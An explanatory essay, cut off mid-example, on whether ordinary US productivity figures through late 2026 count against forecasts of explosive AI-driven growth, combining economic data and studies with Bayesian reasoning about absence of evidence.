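# Does weak productivity evidence count against forecasts of explosive AI growth?

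## The inference from weak productivity data to weak growth forecasts

Forecasts by economists and AI researchers of how much artificial intelligence will speed up economic growth range from a change few people would notice to an economy that doubles in size every two or three years. Productivity statistics, which compare what an economy produces with the labour and capital it uses, are the natural place to look for early signs of either. They show no acceleration near the scale of the highest forecasts, and economists disagree about how much that should count against those forecasts.

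Sceptics argue that a technology that could multiply growth should have noticeably affected national output after four years of use. Capable AI has been widely available since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Yet output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose only 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) also gives 2.1% as the average since 1947. Sceptics conclude that forecasts of explosive growth, meaning about 30% a year or more, should be lowered.

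The economist Frey (2026) argues partly along these lines in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*. He writes that "the economy has not played along" with the predicted boom, and he doubts that AI will match even the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when US output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year. A reader who accepts that will find forecasts of 30% growth absurd, and will therefore treat an argument about a modest boom as evidence against forecasts ten times larger.

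The standard reply is that transformative technologies take time to show up in productivity statistics. Economists call steam, electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies: most of the economy ends up using them, and they prompt further inventions. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the time it took to absorb electricity at 40 years and computers at 20. On that timetable, productivity statistics should look unremarkable after four years, whether or not AI transforms the economy later. AI Frontiers grants that present evidence favours the sceptics, but adds that people who predict explosive growth "are not making a claim about 2026". Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argues from a business perspective that the boom will not appear in the data until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building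 with it.

A long delay before AI raises productivity explains why the data look ordinary today, but it is also a reason to expect ordinary data for some time. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 leading economists. On average they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet they still forecast growth close to its historical trend. Some cited the multi-decade lags seen with electrification, cars and personal computers as a reason. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) also expect "long and variable lags" and conclude that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. The delay is therefore a much better defense of a forecast of explosive growth in 2060 than of one for 2030.

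Electricity's effect on growth also came late, but even then growth was nowhere near 30% a year. AI Frontiers describes the usual effect of a general-purpose technology as a one-off rise in the level of output, after which growth drifts back to its old trend. A forecaster who expects both a delay and explosive growth therefore has to argue that AI will do something that steam and electricity did not. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that AI could replace labour itself. On its account, an economy could build AI workers out of its own output, and the larger workforce would produce the means to build still more.

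### Productivity, and what the growth rates amount to

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so TFP growth is the part of output growth that does not come from added inputs. If a bakery adds 10% to its equipment and then bakes 6% more bread in the same hours, its labour productivity rises by 6%. If equipment accounts for 40% of its costs, its combined inputs rise by about 4%, and its TFP rises by only about 2%.

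Labour productivity and TFP often grow at very different rates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that labour productivity in US private businesses outside farming rose 2.2% in 2025, while TFP rose 0.8%. This difference matters for AI because a country can raise its output per hour by building many data centres, with no gain in TFP.

Differences between growth rates are given in percentage points. A rise in growth from 2% to 3% a year is one percentage point, although the rate has increased by 50%.

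Erdil and Besiroglu count a year's growth as explosive if gross world product, the output of all countries together, exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. They compare output with its earlier peak to exclude recoveries from disasters. If world output fell from 100 to 70 in a war and recovered to 95 the next year, it would have grown by 36%, but that growth would not count as explosive.

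An economy that grows at a steady rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. That gives about 35 years at 2%, about 18 at 4%, and under 3 at 30%.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 10 years (today = 1) | Output after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4% | 17.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | 51 |

Raising annual growth from 2% to 4% would halve the doubling time but cover only a fourteenth of the distance to 30%. Moll and Imas think people misjudge growth rates so badly that they should first decide how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then work out the rate. A country that becomes twice as rich in that time grows 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as rich grows 16.6% a year, a little over half the rate that "explosive" growth requires.

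### How far apart the forecasts are

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) gives one of the lowest estimates, that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years (0.71% in an earlier draft), or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Economists at Goldman Sachs have estimated since 2023 that AI would raise annual US productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points during a decade of wide adoption. The highest figures listed in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) are growth of 18% a year, in a scenario by Korinek and Suh (2024), and 30% a year, in Epoch AI's GATE model (2025).

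These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Acemoglu's is an addition to TFP, Goldman's is an addition to labour productivity growth, and GATE's is the growth rate of world output. AI Frontiers calls the gap between Acemoglu's 0.71% and Korinek's 18% "25-fold", but Acemoglu's figure covers ten years and Korinek's covers one, so the annual gap is more than 200-fold. If the productivity gains passed one for one into output, Acemoglu's would shorten a 35-year doubling time by little more than a year, and Goldman's would shorten it to about 20 years.

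Some of the high numbers are also model outputs rather than predictions. According to Cunningham, Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, has said that he does not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. The model produces that figure under some reasonable settings, but Erdil expects such growth later.

Forecasts also differ in their timing. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* gives a possible start date in its title. Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three paths to 2030 without attaching probabilities to them. AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 on the mildest path, while growth reaches 15% a year on the most extreme. Almost all of the divergence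 between the paths comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues therefore say the muted labour-market effects so far could mean either that the effects will stay small or that the economy is at the very beginning of an extreme change.

### Four situations that people call "no evidence"

Suppose a family pays a builder to insulate the loft, and the builder promises this will lower their heating bill. A year later a neighbour asks whether it worked, and the family says there is no evidence that it did. People say this in four different situations.

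Where nobody has measured AI's effect on productivity, the lack of a recorded gain is not evidence that there was none. The official US figures for business productivity, for example, leave out government, non-profit institutions and households, which together make up nearly a quarter of GDP, so they don't count an hour that AI saves in a state school or at home. AI Frontiers also complains that US agencies collect data on wages by occupation, patent filings and AI adoption, but that nobody systematically uses them to test the rival forecasts.

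Productivity data can fail to show a real gain from AI. They may cover a period in which AI would not yet have raised productivity, or the gain may be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the data. An effect as small as the one Acemoglu expects would be hard to detect in the quarterly figures for the second reason. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics first put annualised growth for the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4% and later raised it to 2.1%. That revision of 0.7 percentage points is about ten times the yearly gain that Acemoglu expects from AI.

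Weak productivity data count more heavily against a forecast if it predicted a gain large enough to show by now, the measurements are reliable, and nothing else is likely to have hidden the gain. When Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, says there is "no evidence", he means roughly that a gain should have been visible and was not. TechRadar's *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms* reports that Slok separated the seven giant US technology companies from the other 493 or so in the S&P 500 share index, and found that revenue per worker and profit margins were flat among the 493. For national output, the clearest case would be a forecast of 30% growth by 2026, since its failure is obvious without a statistical test.

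Finally, the bill may have dropped by a fifth, but after a mild winter in which the eldest child also moved out. The family then knows that the bill fell but has little evidence that the loft was the cause. Similarly, US labour productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle, but the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lists capital investment, managerial skill and workforce effort alongside technology as influences on the measure. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who thinks that AI has helped, perhaps by half a percentage point in total since 2019, but that it is not necessarily responsible for all, or even most, of the faster growth.

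Different promises can be in different situations even when they are checked against the same bills. An unchanged winter bill disproves a promise to halve it at once. It is useless for checking a promised saving of 2%, and it has little direct bearing on a saving due to start next year, when the builder comes back to do the walls. Growth forecasts also differ in size and date, so how far the productivity data should lower any one of them depends on which of the four situations applies to it.

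## What has and has not been measured by late 2026

Labour productivity in the United States is growing faster than it did in the 2010s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published preliminary third-quarter figures on 5 November 2026. The Tribune reported that output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, because output grew at 3.7% while hours worked grew at only 0.1%. An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year, so one good quarter can exaggerate the longer-term trend. Over the full four quarters, productivity rose by a more ordinary 2.1%.

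Whether 2.1% is weak depends on the comparison. In an August 2026 assessment for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, the economist Chad Syverson puts growth at nearly 3% a year during the computer and internet boom of 1995 to 2004. The other rates below are the bureau's.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.1% |
| 1995 to 2004 | nearly 3.0% |
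| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity is now growing at almost exactly its post-war average rate, which looks like an acceleration because growth in the preceding years was unusually weak. Growth looks somewhat better when measured from a later starting point. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026), from the San Francisco Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, gives a rate of 2.5% a year for all businesses from the start of 2023 to mid-2026.

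The Bureau of Labor Statistics has already revised some of these numbers. In March 2026 it lowered its estimate of hours worked in six consecutive quarters and left output unchanged. Together with the addition of data for the fourth quarter of 2025, this raised productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. In August the bureau put growth for 2025 as a whole at 2.1%. In November it raised that figure to 2.3%, according to the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). It now puts growth for 2024 at 3.2%, which is in line with rates during the internet boom, but growth slowed in 2025.

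### Technology, equipment and effort

Output per hour can rise without anyone finding a better way to work, for example when firms use their existing staff and machines more intensively. If the bakery from the earlier example runs its ovens for 12 hours a day instead of eight, it bakes more bread with the same ovens. Ordinary TFP accounts for the extra staff hours, but it counts only how many ovens the bakery owns, not how long they run, so part of the extra bread looks like a gain in efficiency. The same happens if the bakers work faster in a busy month.

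The San Francisco Fed publishes a quarterly TFP series that is adjusted for utilisation, meaning how hard people work and how long firms run their capital. The Fed subtracts its estimate of changes in utilisation from TFP growth, and the result should be closer to technological improvement.

Very little growth in total factor productivity (TFP) remains after adjustment. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (2026), by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives a figure of 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026. In the San Francisco Fed's update of 10 August, adjusted TFP fell by 0.42% over the four quarters to mid-2026, while unadjusted TFP rose by 1.1%. Averaging the quarterly rates in that update gives a rough breakdown of the year's growth in labour productivity.

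| Source of growth, four quarters to mid-2026 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour and a better-qualified workforce | 0.9 |
| Harder use of existing workers and machines | 1.5 |
| Remainder (utilisation-adjusted TFP) | −0.4 |
| Labour productivity growth | 2.0 |

By this measure, American workers produced more because they had more equipment and because firms used their resources more intensively. The adjusted series, which is meant to track technology, falls at an annual rate of more than 2% in each of the first two quarters of 2026. This probably does not mean that technology got worse, since businesses are unlikely to lose know-how that fast. The bank has to infer effort because nobody observes it directly, and it notes that the quarterly data are too limited for some corrections, such as one for the movement of resources between firms. Unrecorded spending on training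 and reorganisation may also hold the measure down, as part of what economists call the productivity J-curve. The adjusted series is decent evidence that no large technological gain has yet spread through the economy, but it is poor evidence about a gain of a few tenths of a point.

Whether a new era of growth seems to have begun depends heavily on which of the two measures is used. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) treats the economy as moving between long spells of high and low productivity growth, and estimates the probability that it is now in a high one. The probability is 57% using labour productivity but 21% using TFP. The bank explains that investment has given workers better tools, but the broader gains that TFP is meant to capture have not arrived. Neither probability depends on whether AI is the cause.

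### How much of the rise economists credit to AI

Economists who accept these numbers still disagree about AI's role in them. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI's productivity gains had begun. Government statisticians had just cut their count of jobs added in 2025, while output had held up. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% that year, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, and took this as a sign that firms were starting to see returns on their early spending on AI. The bureau's March revision supported half of his reasoning, since it lowered hours and left output unchanged. But his estimate was too high. The official figure for 2025 is 2.3% even after the latest upward revision, and it doesn't show what caused the growth.

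Jason Furman has moved part of the way towards Brynjolfsson's view. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026) cites his estimate that about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025 came from spending on data centres and related investment. On that estimate, AI affected the economy mainly through investment rather than use. He has since credited AI with half a percentage point in total of the improvement in productivity. That is about a tenth of the improvement, since growth of 2.2% a year instead of 1.5% adds up to almost 5% more output per hour by late 2026.

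Luck doubts that AI has made a visible contribution. Output per hour rises when output grows faster or when hours grow more slowly. In the late 1990s, output growth rose to about 5% a year from a norm of 3%. After the downturns of 2001 and 2009, productivity jumped because firms cut labour faster than output fell. Luck finds that the present rise resembles the one after the 2009 downturn. Through 2025, output grew about as fast as it had from 2013 to 2019, while labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly.

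Luck grants that this pattern alone would also fit a technology that lets firms manage with fewer people. He prefers the explanation that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did. Surplus workers add little output, so a firm that sheds them raises its output per hour without any new technology. It can shed them only once, so if Luck is right, the faster growth will fade when the surplus is gone.

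Luck tests the two explanations by comparing industries. He uses six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, one of them built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. None of the six predicts where growth in hours worked slowed most after 2022, or where productivity accelerated. The extent to which an industry had held on to surplus workers does predict the slowdown in hours, even when he includes the AI measures in the same regression.

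This is fairly strong evidence that AI did not cause most of the rise up to 2024. It has less bearing on Brynjolfsson's claim, which was about 2025, because the published industry figures stop in 2024. Luck also describes hours as falling, but the bureau's figures show them rising by 0.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Flat hours are compatible with his account, but also with a shortage of workers.

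Like Luck, Federal Reserve Board staff judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly predates generative AI, and they note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. But they are less cautious than Luck about the future. They think it likely that AI will have large and persistent effects on productivity, because it has the usual marks of a general-purpose technology.

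Syverson thinks the data do not settle whether AI caused the acceleration in productivity. He dates the acceleration from mid-2022, after the pandemic's swings in measured productivity had ended. Spending on AI was still small relative to the economy then, so he thinks AI is unlikely to have started the rise on its own. Americans had also begun changing jobs and founding businesses at unusual rates during the recovery from the pandemic, which fits the timing better. But by 2025 investment in AI infrastructure was clearly visible in the national figures, and Syverson thinks that the longer the faster growth lasts, the more plausible it is that AI is an important driver.

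### Syverson's comparison of sectors

If AI is raising productivity, productivity should have grown more in sectors that use AI heavily than in sectors that hardly use it. Syverson checks this with two numbers for each sector of the US economy.

He measures AI use as the share of companies that had adopted it in a 2025 Census Bureau survey of businesses, giving larger employers more weight. Adoption is highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants.

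The other number is the change in the sector's contribution to national productivity growth from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025. Syverson calculates the contribution in each period by multiplying the sector's annual productivity growth by its share of all hours worked. For example, if a sector has a tenth of the country's hours in both periods and its productivity growth rises from 1% to 2% a year, its contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, a change of 0.1.

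Sectors that used AI more did improve more, but the relationship is too weak to rule out chance, partly because an economy has so few sectors. The official US classification has about 20, and with that many, the correlation between two measures has to reach roughly 0.44 before the standard test rejects chance at the 5% level. (A correlation of 1 would put every sector on a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.) A correlation of 0.2 would need nearly 100 sectors to pass the same test. Syverson's comparison could therefore easily miss a real, moderate effect, and his failure to find a clear one is only mild evidence against an effect from AI.

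With so few points, a single unusual sector can also change the result, and here retail does. Its productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers had adopted AI, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were driving the gains. Retail also accounts for a great many working hours, so multiplying by hours gives its improvement more weight. When Syverson leaves retail out, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance.

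He does not recommend leaving retail out, and calls doing so "thin statistical ice". Dropping the observation that fits a theory worst will nearly always make the theory look better. Justifying the exclusion would require an independent reason to think that retail's improvement was irrelevant to the comparison, and an equally thorough search for odd cases among the sectors that support the AI explanation.

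Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause. The later period starts in 2019, so it includes improvements that generative AI could not have produced. Information, finance and professional services also differ from construction and restaurants in ways that mattered after 2020, such as whether staff could work from home. Syverson's weak positive result and Luck's null results are therefore compatible. Syverson and Luck use different measures of AI, and Syverson has an additional year of data, but neither has found a relationship that would convince a sceptic.

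### Immigration, hiring and data centres

Some of the other candidate causes would raise measured productivity by changing who is at work. Mint points out that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from sectors with relatively low productivity, such as farming and construction. Suppose that 90 workers produce $80 worth of output an hour and another ten produce $40. The average is $76. If one of the ten leaves, the average for the remaining 99 is $76.36, almost 0.5% higher, and nobody has become any better at their job. A steep fall in temporary employment has worked in the same direction. (Farming cannot have affected the bureau's headline series, which excludes it, but construction can.)

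Slower hiring also has causes besides AI. Reuters reported in *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%* (The Standard, 2026) that the economy now needs between zero and 40,000 new jobs a month to keep pace with the working-age population, down from more than 150,000 in 2024. Reuters attributes the fall to retirements and the government's immigration crackdown. Employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. If AI had been displacing workers in large numbers, unemployment would more likely have risen. However, young people have found it very hard to get jobs, and Carollo and colleagues see some evidence that AI has affected early-career workers.

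According to Mint, output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of the years since 1950. A gap of that size is therefore weak evidence of a technological revolution.

Investment in data centres is a harder case, because it is an effect of AI but not of people using AI to work better. A data centre counts towards national output while firms are building it, whether or not they later find enough customers for it. Once it is running, it also adds to output per hour. Furman's 90% probably overstates the contribution to growth, since such calculations do not deduct imported equipment such as chips. Still, some of the recent growth in labour productivity could be due to AI investment, even if using AI has not yet saved office workers any time.

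### Evidence from tasks and firms

Researchers have had more success measuring AI's effects in particular jobs, where they can compare people who have an AI tool with similar people who do not. Syverson finds some of these studies convincing. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The agents received it at different times, so those still waiting served as a comparison group. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gains were largest for inexperienced agents and very small for the most experienced.

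*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2025) pooled three randomised trials with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers given access to an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks. The standard error was around 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from a few per cent to nearly 50%.

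The evaluation group METR got the opposite result in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

METR repeated its trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither estimate was clearly different from zero. METR had little confidence in either estimate because many developers had become unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the trial. These were presumably the tasks where AI helped most, in which case the trial understated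 the benefit. The tools have improved since, so all of these experiments tested AI that is out of date by late 2026.

Gains of this size on individual tasks are compatible with the modest national figures. Suppose AI lets people do 15% more per hour on tasks that take up a tenth of all working time. Those tasks then need 13% less time, which frees 1.3% of the country's working hours. If this happens over three years and people use all the saved time to produce more, productivity growth rises by about 0.4 percentage points a year. That would be a real improvement, but small enough that changes in immigration or employers shedding surplus workers could hide it or produce a similar rise. The estimate may also be too high, given how few firms use AI intensively.

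Evidence from companies, the level between individual tasks and the national economy, is mixed. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) describes early signs of benefit at the few large non-technology firms that are furthest ahead with AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Federal Reserve researchers surveyed about 750 corporate executives, who perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure from indicators such as company revenue.

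The researchers attribute this to "delayed output realizations". A firm that uses AI to finish a product design in March instead of June may not sell anything extra until the following year. This is reasonable, but there are other possible explanations. The executives may be wrong, as METR's developers were about their own speed. Staff may spend the time they save on work that brings in no revenue. Or rival firms may all have become more efficient and cut their prices, so that customers received the benefit and revenue stayed the same. Revenue per worker at these firms should start to catch up with what their executives said if the delay is the true explanation, but not if the executives were mistaken.

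### What is missing from the record

U.S. productivity is growing, and researchers have measured gains from AI, but productivity growth has stayed within its historical range. Syverson estimates that earlier general-purpose technologies added between 1 and 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade or two. The improvement since late 2019 is about 0.7 points. Some enthusiasts expect AI to add 5 to 10 points a year, which no economy-wide statistics have shown. Explosive growth would require several times more than that.

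No one has firmly attributed the recent improvement to AI. AI's visible contribution to the national figures could be anywhere from zero, if surplus workers, immigration and the other rival causes explain all of the improvement, to about 0.7 points a year, if they explain none of it, or more if growth would otherwise have slowed. Acemoglu's forecast of roughly 0.07 points a year falls within that range. Goldman Sachs' forecast of 1.5 points is about twice the 0.7-point figure, but it is for a decade of wide adoption, and most firms still make little use of AI.

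## When failing to find evidence counts against a forecast

People who expect explosive growth often answer the lack of an AI boom in the statistics by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The geologist Dugald Bell was among the first to use this phrase, according to Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, but he did not always follow it. Some of Bell's contemporaries thought the sea had once covered Britain and that drifting ice had dropped foreign boulders there. Bell replied in 1897 that such a sea would have left traces "in innumerable localities all over the country", and geologists had found very few.

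Bell had a good reason to ignore the slogan. A sea that covers a country leaves plenty of evidence, so if people search and find almost nothing, the sea was probably never there. The slogan works much better for things that rarely leave a trace. Growth forecasts can predict either kind of thing, and probability theory can show how much ordinary data should lower our confidence in a particular forecast.

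### Bayes' rule and the Law of Likelihood

Let H be a hypothesis, such as "AI will cause explosive growth", and let E be evidence that would support it, such as a sharp acceleration in productivity by the end of 2026. The prior, P(H), is the probability a forecaster gives H before looking at the data, and the posterior, P(H | E), is the probability they give it after seeing E. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of seeing E if H is true. The symbol ¬ means "not", so ¬E means that no sharp acceleration appears.

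Bayes' rule gives the odds between two hypotheses after someone has seen E:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose the neighbour of the family with the insulated loft thinks the insulation is as likely to work as to be useless. The heating bill has a 10% chance of staying the same if the insulation works and an 80% chance if it is useless. The bill stays the same, so the neighbour's odds that the insulation works should fall from 1:1 to 1:8, which is a probability of 11%.

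According to the Law of Likelihood, evidence E favours H₁ over H₂ if P(E | H₁) is greater than P(E | H₂), and the ratio of the two measures how strongly. The law uses only this ratio, not the priors, so people with very different priors can agree about which hypothesis the evidence favours. That hypothesis can still be improbable if it started out improbable enough.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses these ideas to show that the slogan is false whenever someone has looked for real evidence and failed to find it. If seeing E would raise the probability of H, then E must be more likely when H is true than when it is false:

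P(E | H) > P(E | ¬H)

E either appears or does not, so the probability of its not appearing is one minus the probability that it does. Subtracting both sides from one reverses the inequality:

P(¬E | H) < P(¬E | ¬H)

Failing to observe E is therefore more likely if H is false, which makes it evidence against H. The proof works for any prior strictly between 0 and 1. *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens 2008) calls this the "risk principle", because running a test that might support a hypothesis always risks a result that counts against it. A forecaster who would have cited a productivity boom in 2026 as support for explosive growth has to accept that the lack of one is evidence against it.

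### How large the fall should be

The proof gives only the direction of the change. For the size, it helps to notice, as Read the Sequences' *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* does, that the prior is a weighted average of the two possible posteriors:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(¬E) × P(H | ¬E)

Rearranging gives the fall in the probability of H when E does not appear:

P(H) − P(H | ¬E) = [P(E) / P(¬E)] × [P(H | E) − P(H)]

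If a piece of evidence fails to appear, the forecast's probability should fall by the amount the evidence would have raised it, multiplied by the odds that the evidence would appear. Suppose a forecaster gave a productivity boom by 2026 a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and a boom would have raised their probability of explosive growth by 45 points, from 30% to 75%. If no boom comes, that probability should fall by a ninth as much, 5 points, to 25%. When the evidence is as likely to appear as not, the fall is as large as the rise would have been.

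The chance of seeing E depends partly on how likely E is if H is true. The next table uses a 30% prior for H and a 5% chance of seeing E if H is false.

| Chance of E if H is true | Probability of H if E appears | Probability of H if E does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 29% |
| 50% | 81% | 18% |
| 90% | 89% | 4% |
| 99% | 89% | 0.4% |

A vague hypothesis loses almost nothing when E fails to appear. In the last two rows, making a confident prediction even more confident barely helps H if the prediction succeeds, but if it fails, H is left with a tenth of the probability it would have had with the less confident prediction.

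Stephens adds that whether missing evidence counts against a claim depends on background knowledge. Bear tracks in the snow are evidence of a bear, so a lack of tracks is normally evidence that no bear came. But if a friend staying in the cabin always covers up the tracks, clean snow is equally likely whether or not a bear came, so it isn't evidence for either. Similarly, an economist who knows of something that would hide AI's gains from the statistics has to allow for it. They also have to allow for the statistics' detection power, which is the chance that a gain of a given size would show up in the figures if it existed.

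### Missing fossils

The philosopher Elliott Sober used fossils to show why the slogan can be false and still give sensible advice. If two living species have a common ancestor, creatures intermediate between them probably once existed. Finding a fossil of such an intermediate is evidence for common ancestry, so by the proof above, searching and finding none is evidence against it.

Some invented numbers show how weak that evidence can be. Suppose an intermediate form certainly existed if the species share an ancestor, and had a 10% chance of existing if they do not. If it did exist, suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it left a fossil that the expedition finds. The probability of a find is then 0.1% under common ancestry and 0.01% under separate ancestry, so a find multiplies the odds of common ancestry by ten. Finding nothing multiplies them by 0.999/0.9999, which lowers them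 by less than 0.1%.

If the chance of finding a fossil were one in two instead, finding one would still multiply the odds by ten. Finding none would now multiply them by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, nearly halving them. Sober thinks people repeat the slogan because the effect is often so small that ignoring it does no harm.

Acemoglu predicts such a small productivity gain that we could easily miss it in the data, so failing to find it is only weak evidence against his forecast. Failing to find evidence would count much more heavily against a forecast of 30% growth by 2026, because growth that fast would be hard to miss.

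### Three forecasts and one ordinary set of data

Most forecasts of explosive growth do not give 2026 as the date, so it helps to separate the possible dates. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster assigned a 70% chance to AI bringing modest growth, 10% to explosive growth with clear signs by 2026, and 20% to explosive growth with clear signs only later. The forecaster put the chance of seeing no acceleration by 2026 at 95% if growth was modest, 10% if it was explosive with early signs, and 90% if it was explosive with later signs.

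"No acceleration" here means that productivity growth does not rise above its historical range. The recent US pickup is well within that range and is consistent with all three hypotheses. It would be evidence for one of them only if a small pickup were more likely under that hypothesis than under the others.

To update, the forecaster multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total, 85.5%.

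| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of no acceleration | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest growth | 70% | 95% | 66.5% | 78% |
| Explosive, signs by 2026 | 10% | 10% | 1.0% | 1% |
| Explosive, signs later | 20% | 90% | 18.0% | 21% |

The probability of explosive growth falls from 30% to 22%, and almost all of the loss comes from the early version. The late version rises by about one percentage point, even though the data lower its odds relative to modest growth from 0.286 to 0.271. It rises only because the early version's probability falls nearly to zero, and what the early version loses goes to late explosive growth and modest growth.

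Because of that small rise, someone might treat ordinary data as a sign that an explosion is coming. The essay on Read the Sequences describes a notorious mistake of this kind. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then a senior Californian official, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that they were waiting for a coordinated strike. The lack of sabotage was actually evidence that no secret network existed, because it was more likely without a network, even though a network might also have waited.

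Changing the inputs one at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change to the example | Explosive growth, before | Explosive growth, after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% |
| All 30% on the early version | 30% | 4% |
| 20% early and 10% late | 30% | 14% |
| All 30% on the late version | 30% | 29% |
| Early version gave ordinary data a 1% chance | 30% | 21% |
| Late version gave ordinary data a 50% chance | 30% | 14% |
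| Modest growth gave ordinary data a 70% chance | 30% | 28% |
| Both explosive priors doubled | 60% | 50% |

When the forecaster expected signs has the most effect on the updated forecast. Depending on how they split the same 30% between early and late, they should end up between 4% and 29%. Whether ordinary data had a 10% or a 1% chance under the early version makes little difference, because that version started with only ten of the 30 percentage points.

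The row about modest growth shows that if "modest" includes a boost large enough that it should often have been visible by now, ordinary data count against modest growth too, and the probability of explosive growth falls much less. The last row shows why people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the forecast. The data multiply the odds of explosive growth by two-thirds whatever the prior, so someone who began at 60% should still think it as likely as not.

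Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds to explosive growth by the end of the century. Their forecast allows for many late dates, so data showing ordinary growth in 2026 should lower those odds only slightly. Anyone who put most of their probability on the mid-2020s should have changed their mind almost completely.

### Waiting for something that may never come

The three-hypothesis example has only two dates, "by 2026" and "later". A forecaster who checks the figures every year may have to interpret a longer series of years without the expected evidence. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied how people reason about this kind of repeated, unsuccessful search.

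In one of their problems, there is an 80% chance that an assistant put a letter in a desk and a 20% chance that the letter is somewhere else. The desk has eight drawers, and if the letter is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any of them. Someone opens the drawers one at a time and keeps finding them empty.

| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
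| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

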